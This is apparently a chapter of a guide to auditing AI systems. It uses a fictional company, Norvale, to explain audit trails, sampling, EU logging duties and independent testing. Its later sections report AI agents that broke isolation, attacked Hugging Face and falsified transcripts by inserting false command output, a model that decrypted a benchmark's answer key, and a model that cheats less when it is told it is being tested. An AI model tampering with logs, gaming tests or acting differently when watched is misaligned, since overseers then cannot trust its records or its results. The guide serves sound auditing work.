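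METR supplemented the companies' answers with access to their most capable internal models, its own evaluations and the results of its three-week exercise at Anthropic. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

The companies took part on generous terms. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Participants could also redact or anonymise information they had supplied, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected some decisions, such as leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. However,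 no company had the right to approve the final report, which METR calls an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

### What Norvale's release engineer says

In stage 2, Norvale's auditors ask a release engineer about the most recent release, a new version of the model. The engineer ran the test suite, sent the results to the safety lead and waited for the sign-off. The auditors then ask about the last change to the system prompt. The engineer says that editors publish those changes from their own tool, without going through the release team or running the test suite.

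The auditors ask the engineer how they know this. The engineer helped set up the editors' tool and never connected it to the suite, because a full run takes four hours and the editors wanted to correct wording the same day. The auditors interview an editor and the safety lead, each alone, and ask them similar questions.

| Person | Account | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Release engineer | System-prompt changes go live without the suite | The tool's settings; the list of test runs |
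| Editor | Shortened the prompt last Tuesday and published it within the hour; had never heard that the tests applied | The prompt's version history |
| Safety lead | Every update passes the suite; an "update" means a new model or filter | Sign-offs, and the changes they cover |

All three accounts could be true, although the safety lead's seems to contradict the other two. The safety lead doesn't count a change to the prompt as an update, and nothing in the procedure classifies it as one. An auditor who had interviewed only the safety lead would have been satisfied.

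The engineer's account deserves more weight than a reassuring one would, because people seldom invent failings in their own work. But it could be out of date. Another engineer may have connected the tool to the suite last month, so that the tests now run in the background without the editors noticing. The auditors therefore don't record a non-conformity yet. They ask for the prompt's version history and the list of test runs that same afternoon, before anyone has had much time to alter them.

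## Sampling records and audit trails

The records Norvale's auditors asked for confirm the editor's story. The system prompt's version history shows that the shortened wording went live last Tuesday morning, and the list of test runs is empty for that day, so nobody has connected the editors' tool to the test suite. But one untested change could be an exception, and the auditors don't yet know how often this happens or whether they can rely on the records.

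### What an audit trail holds

With a good audit trail, an assessor can work out which version of a system customers were using on a given day, how it got there and what went wrong with it. For an AI system this takes several kinds of record:

| Record | What it should contain | What Norvale's auditors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | An identifier and date for every model, system prompt and filter | What customers were using on a given day |
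| Training and test runs | The settings, the data, the version tested, the times and the result | Whether the suite ran on the version that Norvale released |
| Approvals | Who approved which version, and when | Whether the sign-off came before the release |
| Deployments | The version, the time, and the person or program that released it | How many changes reached customers |
| Overrides | Who bypassed a control or reversed the system's output, and why | How often engineers skip the tests |
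| Alerts and incidents | The time, the severity, who responded and the outcome | Whether anyone dealt with the problem |

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from one of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, has a longer list that includes the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), samples of its data, and the source code.

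These records are usually kept in different tools. The ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group's *Auditing Digital Processes* (2020) warns that errors are likely where programs exchange data. It advises auditors to ask which programs are in use, how they interact and who is authorized to change them. At Norvale, the release tool and the editors' tool both send changes to the same servers, but an auditor who asked to see "the release system" would probably have seen only the release tool.

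### Logging duties in the EU

The AI Act's Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let deployers (the organisations that use the system) monitor how it operates.

Only remote biometric identification has a fixed minimum for what must be logged. For each use, the log must include the start and end times, the database searched, any input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For everything else, the provider decides which events are relevant, so two makers of CV-sorting tools could log very different events and both believe they comply.

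According to INNOQ's *Article Browser*, an online guide to the Act, Article 19 requires a provider that remains in control of a system to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other EU or national law sets a longer period. The website Agent Liability EU gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26. The provider must keep the technical documentation much longer, for ten years.

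The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for annual audits. A provider could lawfully delete half a year's logs before the assessor arrived. The approvals for changes made in that period would remain, but nobody could reconstruct what the changes did. The assessor should therefore agree a longer retention period with the provider when planning the audit. Norvale's assistant is not a high-risk system, so the auditors can hold the company only to its own procedures.

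Two standards should eventually make the logging duty more specific. National standards bodies voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the standard had reached the final draft stage. DIN's project page for the German version, *Artificial intelligence*, dates the standard 2026 but still lists the text as a final draft.

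The second standard, EN 18229-1, matters more for the AI Act because it is intended to become a harmonised standard. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log. In June it was still at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. Until it is finished and the Commission has published a reference to it, following either text will not give a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 12.

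### Are the records complete?

An update that is missing from the log can't turn up in a sample, so auditors check that the log is complete before they draw one. They can first look for gaps in the numbering. If release 117 is missing, somebody may have cancelled it or deleted the entry, and the auditors should ask which. But this check won't reveal a change that never went through the release tool.

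To find changes missing from the release log, the auditors need a source that the release team doesn't control. Norvale's servers keep their own record of every change to the assistant. That record lists 240 changes for last year, while the release log lists 222. The other 18 all match entries in the system prompt's version history. If the auditors had sampled from the release log, they would have found no changes to the prompt, even if they had checked every entry.

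They can similarly check the number of test runs against the bill for computing time. A full run takes four hours, so the bill puts a rough upper limit on how many runs there were. Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant output would have been the same kind of check.

#### Tracing messages at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI last summer included a more elaborate test of completeness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data and depended on OpenAI to supply it.

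They received the agents' messages and a set of transcripts, which record what each agent did and its reasoning. To find out how much the transcripts left out, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the actions behind only three of those in the first set of about 285 transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

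OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the search found the exact action behind 93 and the likely source of six more, leaving one untraced. Without the first test, the investigators might have based their conclusions on less than a third of the activity.

### Has anyone altered them?

People should not be able to edit logs of their own work. At Norvale, the auditors would ask who can change or delete sign-offs, and would be concerned if the safety lead could. They could also ask an engineer to try to delete a test entry while they watch.

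The same rule applies to AI agents, since agents weakened or evaded monitoring in several incidents in 2026. The agents in the Hugging Face attack often edited the log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded them through a separate mechanism.

Some agents did manage to falsify records in another way, by starting a background program that waited for a command containing a chosen word and then inserted false output into the result. The transcript accurately recorded the altered result. METR found this tampering in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, though it could not rule out tampering that left no trace. Restricting access to the log would not have prevented these false entries, because the agents altered the output before it reached the log.

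A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash 40 = H(entry 40, hash 39)

If somebody backdates the sign-off in entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash breaks the link to entry 41. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as its certification body, which can later check that the log still produces the same hash. But a hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged or an entry that was false from the start.

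### Tracing in both directions

To trace backwards, the auditors start with the version of the assistant now answering customers. They read the identifiers of its model, system prompt and filter from the server, then look for a test run on that exact combination and a sign-off dated before the release.

At Norvale, the assessors find a test run and a sign-off for the current model, but both are for the system prompt used before last Tuesday. The safety lead approved a version that customers no longer get. Changing the prompt undermines the earlier approval of the model, because nobody has tested the model with the new prompt.

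The direction matters because if the auditors had started from the sign-offs and looked for the matching releases, they would have found a release for every sign-off and missed the changes that had no sign-off.

Auditors need to trace incidents forwards, from the first report to the resolution. *Auditing Digital Processes* lists the ability to link bad outcomes to corrective actions as something to audit. Suppose the auditors pick a May complaint from a customer who said the assistant had promised a refund Norvale doesn't offer. A complaint handler opened a ticket, an editor added a sentence to the prompt, and the handler closed the ticket that afternoon. The auditors find no test run to show that the new sentence worked, so this is another change Norvale didn't test.

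### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of all updates breaks the rule. An update picked at random then has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, and a random sample of *n* updates misses the problem entirely with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of updates lack a sign-off, a sample of 25 misses all of them 28% of the time, because 0.95<sup>25</sup> is about 0.28. To bring that chance below 5%, the auditors need to sample at least 59 updates, since 0.95<sup>58</sup> is just over 0.05 and 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under. If all 59 have sign-offs, the auditors can rule out with 95% confidence that 5% or more of updates lack one.

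| Random sample | Chance of missing a 1% problem | Chance of missing a 5% problem | Chance of missing a 10% problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 25 | 78% | 28% | 7% |
| 59 | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |

Ruling out a given rate with 95% confidence requires a sample size of about 3 divided by that rate. For a 1% rate, the exact figure is 299, which is more than the total number of Norvale's updates.

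Even if a sample of 59 is clean, the rate of unsigned updates could still be just under 5%. At Norvale that would mean 11 unsigned updates a year, and one of them might cause harm.

#### Small populations

The formula assumes the population is large. In a small population, each good item the auditors remove raises the share of bad ones among the rest, so they need a smaller sample. If *D* of *N* items are bad, the exact chance that a sample of *n* items misses them all is the number of ways to choose *n* items from the *N* − *D* good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all *N*.

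If 5% of Norvale's 240 updates are bad, that makes 12, and a sample of 52 is enough to bring the chance of missing all of them below 5%. The reduction in sample size is small because 240 is still fairly large. If a company made only 20 updates and one was bad, the auditors would have to check 19 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well check all 20.

#### Random or targeted

These calculations apply only if every update has the same chance of selection, so the auditors should draw the sample themselves with a random number generator. The calculations don't hold if Norvale chooses the sample or the auditors take the latest 59 updates. The latest 59 would cover about three months, so the auditors would miss any problems from last spring, however many there were.

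In a targeted sample, auditors choose records where they already suspect problems. For example, a company might make 200 updates, 20 of them urgent fixes, and its engineers might skip the tests for half of the urgent ones. A random sample of ten updates would miss all the untested ones about 60% of the time, while a sample of ten urgent fixes would almost certainly include several. But even if half of those ten fixes were untested, the auditors couldn't conclude that half of all the company's updates were.

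The two kinds of sample are used to answer different questions, so an assessor with enough time should use both. The results should be reported separately, because a rate calculated from the combined results would have no clear meaning.

#### Norvale's sample

Norvale's auditors draw a random sample of 59 of the 240 changes from the servers' record, not the release log. At ten minutes per change, the sample takes almost ten hours, or more than one of their 11.5 auditor days.

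The auditors find that 55 changes have a sign-off dated before release and four do not, a failure rate of about 7% in the sample. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 2% to 16%, or about 5 to 39 changes over the year. The interval would be a little narrower if it accounted for the auditors having already seen a quarter of the year's changes. Even one missing sign-off would breach Norvale's procedure, but the auditors must also consider how serious the breach is.

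All four are changes to the system prompt, so the auditors can check the other 14 prompt changes directly instead of estimating. None of those has a sign-off either, which brings the total to 18 unsigned changes out of 240.

The 55 releases with sign-offs are also useful evidence, because all of them went through the release team. If 5% of that team's 222 releases lacked a sign-off, a sample of 55 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time, so the team seems to follow the rule. But the sample doesn't establish that the safety lead read the test results.

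Similar caution applies to the message-tracing test at OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. With one untraced message in a sample of 100, the true share of untraced messages could be just over 5%, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim.

### Too many records to read

Norvale's auditors can read 59 records in a little over a day. At OpenAI, three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the records and also provided the credits for free.

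The investigators read selected passages themselves and had AI agents search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. A random sample would not have been enough. If one transcript in 1,300 contained a serious deception, a sample of 59 would miss it 95% of the time. Sampling works well for estimating how common something is, but when a single case matters, finding it requires a search of all the records.

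The AI agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified command results. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what several of the searches produced.

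The choice of model for the analysis agents is harder to defend. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, though OpenAI might have objected to sending it confidential transcripts.

An assessor can use the sampling formula to check an AI reader. If a person rereads 59 randomly chosen records that the AI marked as clean and agrees that all of them are clean, the AI is probably missing problems in fewer than 5% of such records. This is practical for release tickets but much less so for OpenAI's transcripts, where METR found that short passages were hard to interpret without a lot of context.

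Some of the work could have been avoided by recording the time of each action from the start, which would have taken very little effort. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could make a late sign-off at Norvale look timely.

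### Continuous auditing

A program that can read the records can check all of them, as often as the company likes. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. Its specification describes an alternative, Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment (CABCA). ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't require this method.

The company first collects the requirements that apply to its system. It identifies the risks behind each requirement and turns the requirement into a metric with a threshold, a measurement method and a schedule. It records all this in a machine-readable file. A program then collects evidence such as logs, configurations and incident reports, compares the measurements with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. A new cycle may start on a schedule, after an update, or when something goes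 wrong, such as a drop in performance. It must be possible to trace from each original requirement to its results and back.

One of ETSI's worked examples is an assistant that summarises support tickets and must not leak personal data. A scanner checks the assistant's outputs and logs for personal data every week and after each deployment, and at most 0.5% may contain any. The scanner finds personal data in 0.3%, so the program reports that the system conforms. In the other example, a sales-forecasting model's input data has drifted too far from its training data. The program changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and records a plan to retrain the model within about a week.

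The company can review the results itself or give an outside assessor access to them. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's systems could renew or revoke automatically as new evidence arrives. That would be a big improvement on a certificate that stays valid for months after the system has changed.

CABCA still depends heavily on the company under assessment, which chooses the metrics, builds the measuring tools and supplies the evidence. An outside assessor may verify these choices or formally accept them. If the company accepts a risk, the assessment no longer covers it. Requirements also have to be measurable, which makes it hard to include questions such as whether staff feel able to report problems.

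Even a good metric may make a system look safer than it is. If 0.3% of the entries in a million-entry log contain personal data, that is 3,000 entries, and the system would still count as conforming. The measured rate also includes only the leaks that the scanner detects. If the scanner misses half of the leaks, the true rate is 0.6% and the system should have failed.

Norvale could write a program that compares every change on its servers with the list of sign-offs each night, which would eliminate sampling error. The program would have flagged the first unsigned change to the system prompt within a day, but only if Norvale had specified that prompt changes count as updates. Before the auditors arrived, the safety lead would have left them out.

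## Testing the AI system independently

Norvale's customers are using the current model with the shortened system prompt, a combination nobody has tested. The auditors can't find out from documents, interviews or logs how often this combination gives harmful answers, so someone has to ask it questions and read the replies.

The audit plan only included repeating part of Norvale's own test suite. Because an untested prompt raises the risk, the certification body adds two days to the audit and brings in a technical expert who builds safety tests for chatbots.

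### Witnessing, repeating or designing a test

An assessor who witnesses a test watches the developer's staff run it, checks which version they use and keeps a copy of the output. This is cheap, and it works for data that can't leave the building. If the result is close to the one in the developer's records, the assessor knows that the test exists, that staff can run it and that the records are roughly right. But the developer still controls the equipment and has chosen the questions.

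An assessor who doubts the recorded results can repeat the test on equipment that the developer doesn't control. The two results will rarely match exactly, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If Norvale's assistant gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time, about 98% of runs of 1,000 questions will produce between one and ten of them. Three harmful answers in the recorded test and eight in the repeat would therefore be no reason to doubt the record. Repeating a test can't reveal problems in areas it doesn't cover, such as refunds if Norvale's suite has no questions about them.

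The assessor can find such gaps only by designing a new test. This is the most expensive option, and the result is harder to interpret because two sets of questions may give different rates without either being wrong. It is worth the cost when a missed harm would be serious, when the developer's suite looks narrow, or when engineers have used the suite for so long that they may have tuned the product to it. Norvale's auditors choose a new test and plan to repeat the suite if their results disagree with the company's.

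### What a notified body may demand

Norvale's auditors can run only the tests that the company agrees to. A notified body assessing a high-risk system has legal powers, which the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out and which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. Each comes with a condition:

| Power | Condition | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the training, validation and testing data | It is relevant, and limited to what the task requires | Check whether test items also appear in the training data |
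| Require more evidence or further tests from the provider | The notified body needs them for a proper assessment | Ask for results on a group of people the provider left out |
| Run its own tests | The provider's tests do not satisfy it | Try items the provider has never seen |
| Access to the training and trained models, including relevant parameters | It is necessary, other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and the notified body gives reasons | Examine what happens inside the model |

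The third power is also a duty, though the notified body has some discretion. It shouldn't certify a system based on tests it considers poor just because better ones would be expensive.

If the system doesn't meet the requirements, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, which could cost far more than the assessment. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, during which it may run additional tests on the system. The provider must give it access to the premises where design, development and testing take place.

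### Standards for testing

Annex VII doesn't define "adequate" tests, but a draft European standard, prEN 18285, should help. According to VDE, it lists the types of evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements, sets out the phases of an assessment and divides responsibilities between the provider and the assessment body.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is the main international effort to standardize the tests themselves. Part 2, published in November 2025, gives an overview of testing AI systems and explains how to apply ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to AI (ISO, 2025). Testers select techniques based on the risks of the system and its development. The intended readers include auditors and regulators as well as test engineers.

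The other parts are less advanced:

| Part | Subject | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Committee got the first draft back in October 2025; second draft reached the approval stage in February 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave | Early stage in April 2025 |
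| 8 | Generative systems that work from prompts | Planned as part of the series |

ISO records that Part 3's first draft was returned, and the Serbian standards institute lists the later step for Part 3 and the stage of Part 7. Part 8 would be the most useful to Norvale's auditors. Even with the complete series, they would still have to decide how many harmful answers are too many for a shop's assistant.

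### From a requirement to a pass rule

#### A measurable criterion

Two testers could apply Norvale's limit of 0.5% harmful answers and get very different results unless they first agree on what counts as harmful. The auditors and Norvale settle on any answer that could lead a customer to risk injury, lose money or give up a legal right. They also have to define the questions, since an assistant that answers safely about parcel tracking might still give dangerous advice about faulty chargers. They agree to count single answers rather than whole conversations. Counting conversations would raise the rate, because one harmful answer out of ten would make the entire conversation harmful.

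The auditors also record how many questions Norvale's assistant answers usefully, because an assistant could meet the limit on harmful answers by refusing every question.

#### The version in use

Before the run, the auditors read the identifiers of the model, system prompt, filter and tools from the server that answers customers. They send their questions through Norvale's website from an ordinary customer account, so they pass through the same filters as other customers' questions.

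The auditors also read the identifiers again after the run. Norvale makes 240 updates a year, or about one every eight working hours, so a four-hour run during office hours has a more than one-in-three chance of overlapping with an update. The results would then mix two versions. To avoid this, Norvale could stop updating the assistant for an afternoon, or the auditors could discard any answers given after the update and ask those questions again.

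If a company rents its model from a supplier, the supplier may change the model without changing its name. The auditors should ask for a dated version that the supplier has promised not to change.

#### Undisclosed questions

The technical expert draws 1,000 questions at random from last month's customer conversations, no more than one per conversation, and removes names and order numbers. Norvale holds all the conversations, but the expert keeps the list of chosen questions secret because Norvale's engineers could tune the assistant to them.

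Real questions are a good basis for estimating what customers experience, but a random sample may include few about the worst dangers. For the medicines version of the assistant, the expert would add a set of questions about dosage and allergies and report those results separately.

#### The pass rule

The auditors write down the rule for passing the test before they see any answers. Otherwise, an auditor who likes the company might pass a system that gave nine harmful answers, and one who distrusts the company might fail a system that gave six.

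A single run of 1,000 questions can't separate a rate just below 0.5% from one just above it. The auditors therefore divide the possible results into three ranges:

| Harmful answers in 1,000 | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Good evidence that the rate is below 0.5% | At a true rate of 0.5%, a result this low would occur about 4% of the time |
| 2 to 9 | Inconclusive; test more if the risk justifies it | Either conclusion would be wrong too often |
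| 10 or more | Good evidence that the rate is above 0.5% | At a true rate of 0.5%, a result this high would occur about 3% of the time |

The middle range is wide, so even a good product would usually need a longer test. An assistant with a true rate of only 0.2% would land in the lowest range about 41% of the time. Norvale's own rule, a pass for five or fewer, avoids the longer test but relies on weaker evidence. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 0.5% passes it about 62% of the time.

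The choice depends on who should bear the burden of proof. For delivery questions, the auditors could reasonably accept Norvale's claim unless the test contradicts it. For medicines, Norvale should have to show that the rate of harmful answers is below the limit. Under the formula used for sampling the updates, this would take 598 questions with no harmful answers, or a longer test with a few.

Splitting the results into many categories raises the risk of a false alarm. If the auditors test 20 independent categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. Before testing, they should name the categories that matter, and they should treat an unexpected result in any other category as a reason for a further test.

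#### Checking the grader

Reading 1,000 answers at half a minute each would take a person more than eight hours, so the expert uses a language model as a grader to flag harmful ones. The grader's mistakes matter a great deal when harmful answers are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If 0.5% of the answers were actually harmful, it would flag about 9.5 in 1,000 on average, more than half of them wrongly. It would flag 12 or more about a quarter of the time, even though the assistant met the limit.

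People therefore have to read every flagged answer. The grader flags 17 of the assistant's answers, and the expert mixes these with 40 that the grader passed, so the readers don't know which were flagged. Two people score them independently and agree that 12 of the flagged answers are harmful and that the rest are not.

The grader may also have missed some harmful answers. Reading 40 unflagged answers isn't enough to rule this out, because a sample that small could easily include none of a handful of harmful answers among nearly a thousand. A better check is to plant answers already known to be harmful. If the grader flags 45 of 50 planted answers, it misses about one in ten, and the true number of harmful answers in the test is probably nearer 13 than 12.

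### Twelve harmful answers in 1,000

The count of 12 falls in the highest range of the pass rule. If Norvale's claim held and each answer had a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the probability of 12 or more would be

1 − Σ<sub>*k*=0…11</sub> C(1000, *k*) × 0.005<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.995<sup>1000−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. This happens to be the same figure as Norvale's limit, but it is the chance of so bad a result if the claim is true. It doesn't mean that the claim has a 0.5% chance of being true, which would also depend on how believable the claim was before the test.

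The observed rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. If the true rate were 0.6%, a result of 12 or more would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 2.1%, 12 or fewer would be equally rare. The auditors should report the interval with the rate, because readers who saw only "1.2%" might think the test had measured the true rate exactly.

The test is weaker evidence that the assistant has got worse. Suppose that Norvale's last suite run, on the old prompt, gave five harmful answers in 1,000. That figure also has an interval, from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If both runs had the same underlying rate, the auditors' run would contain at least 12 of the 17 harmful answers about 7% of the time, which is unusual but not rare enough to rule out chance.

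Norvale's safety lead may point out that the company's own results have always been within the limit. Several things besides chance could explain the difference:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Customers' real questions are harder than the suite's | Run the suite on the version the auditors tested |
| The shortened prompt made the assistant less safe | Ask the same 1,000 questions with the old prompt |
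| The auditors are stricter about what is harmful | Have Norvale's graders score the answers without knowing the auditors' scores |
| Engineers have tuned the assistant to the suite | Write new questions on the suite's own topics and compare the results |
| The harmful answers all come from one fault | See how many topics the 12 answers cover |

Asking the same questions with both prompts is more informative than using a different set for each, because neither prompt then gets harder questions. Suppose the old prompt leads to harmful answers on five of the questions, including four of the 12 that went wrong with the new prompt. Eight questions then go wrong only with the new prompt and one only with the old. If the wording made no difference, a split at least this lopsided against the new prompt would occur about 2% of the time, so the editor's change would be the main suspected cause.

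The last explanation in the table affects the statistics as well. The calculations assume that one answer tells the auditors nothing about the next. If the expert had written 100 questions and reworded each ten times, a question that failed once would probably fail again. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample size:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* measures how alike the results in a group are, from 0 to 1. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.3, the 1,000 questions would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 0.3% to 3.4%, which includes Norvale's 0.5%, so the auditors could no longer say the test contradicted the claim. Drawing each question from a separate conversation avoids most of this problem.

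The 12 answers are unacceptable whichever explanation is correct, but Norvale needs the correct one to know whether to fix the prompt, the suite or its definition of harm.

### How much access the assessor needs

Norvale's auditors tested the assistant by asking it questions, as a customer would. This query-only access is enough to check a claim about the answers customers get, but it is much less useful for finding out why a system misbehaves or whether it would behave differently outside a test.

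*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the classic argument for letting auditors do more than query a model. It contrasts queries with "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal activity, and with access to surrounding material such as code, training data and internal test results. White-box access allows stronger tests and can help an auditor trace a failure to its cause. The paper also suggests ways to protect the developer, including secure facilities where auditors could work on a model without taking a copy away.

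Two years later, outside testing has changed less than that argument might have led one to hope. Queries are still the norm, although Charnock and colleagues report that some evaluators have received unreleased models or versions with safeguards removed. The main levels now look like this:

| Access | What the assessor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished product | How often customers would get a bad answer | Whether the model or a filter prevented the harm |
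| Queries to several versions, with and without filters | How much each safeguard contributes | What the model represents internally |
| Weights and internal activity | Possible causes, and signs that the model recognised the test | How the company uses and supervises the model |
| Employee-like access | How the model, the staff and the live safeguards work together | Whatever the company keeps from its own comparable staff |

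One argument for the deepest access is that testing shortly before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if this argument were accepted, but the incident does support the argument.

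Demand for outside testing is likely to grow. Charnock and colleagues point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. If those evaluators can only query the models, the requirement will produce more tests of the same limited kind.

More access to a model is not always worth having. Measuring a model's internal activity takes rare skills, the results are open to interpretation, and every person who can reach the weights adds a security risk. Norvale's auditors don't need this access, because the requirement they are checking is about the model's answers. An assessor checking a developer's claim that its model doesn't deceive people would have a strong reason to ask for it.

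### When the developer submits a special version

A well-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one occurred in April 2025, when Meta announced its Llama 4 models with a high score on LMArena, a website that ranks models by having visitors choose between two anonymous answers. The version that ranked second was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

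Meta's announcement had called the model an experimental chat version, so the substitution was not secret. LMArena still said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it changed its own policies. The votes were genuine and a recount would have given the same result, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about a different model.

An assessor with access to the weights can guard against this by comparing the hash of the tested file with the hash of the file in use. With query-only access, the best protection is to test through the route customers use, without telling the developer which account the assessor is using. The assessor can also repeat a small part of the test on the product after release. A large change in the results would need explaining, even if the developer insisted the two versions were the same.

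### When test items leak

A test also loses its value if the system was trained on the answers. Developers train models on huge quantities of text from the web, where popular tests and their solutions circulate. A model that has learned the answers may do well on the test but badly on new questions of the same kind.

Models that can search the web may find a test's answers while taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) examines BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online. Its answers had leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the protected answers. Encrypting a public answer key is therefore weak protection against a capable model with a web browser.

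Test authors often put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers search for the string and everyone who copies the questions also copies the string. Unpublished questions are safer for Norvale's auditors, but once the assistant has answered them, the questions and answers are stored in Norvale's conversation logs. If Norvale uses those logs to train the next version, the auditors will need new questions for the surveillance audit.

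### When the model recognises the test

A model can work out that it is being tested even when the questions are kept secret. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could do this. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then asked each model which kind it was reading.

The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfectly telling the two apart gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Three leading models also classified transcripts from a group of well-known benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time on average.

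These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked directly. Models may not do this unprompted, and Li and colleagues did not study whether recognition changed behaviour. Every model rated Claude's real conversations as less test-like than those of other models, so a careless choice of transcripts could change which model seemed most aware. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this effect.

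In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no ability to recognize tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

#### Does recognition change behaviour?

In the largest recent comparison of how models behave in safety tests and in real use, all six models did worse in the tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how the models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The result is the opposite of the obvious fear, which is that models behave well when they notice a test and worse afterwards.

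This may be because the models misjudged the test's purpose. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective shifted its results substantially, and telling it a wrong one shifted them in the opposite direction. Poor results in such a test might therefore reflect confusion about the task as well as unsafe tendencies.

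At least one new model, however, appears to cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The post describes a couple of days' work on one task and presents its findings as tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is too large for an assessor to ignore.

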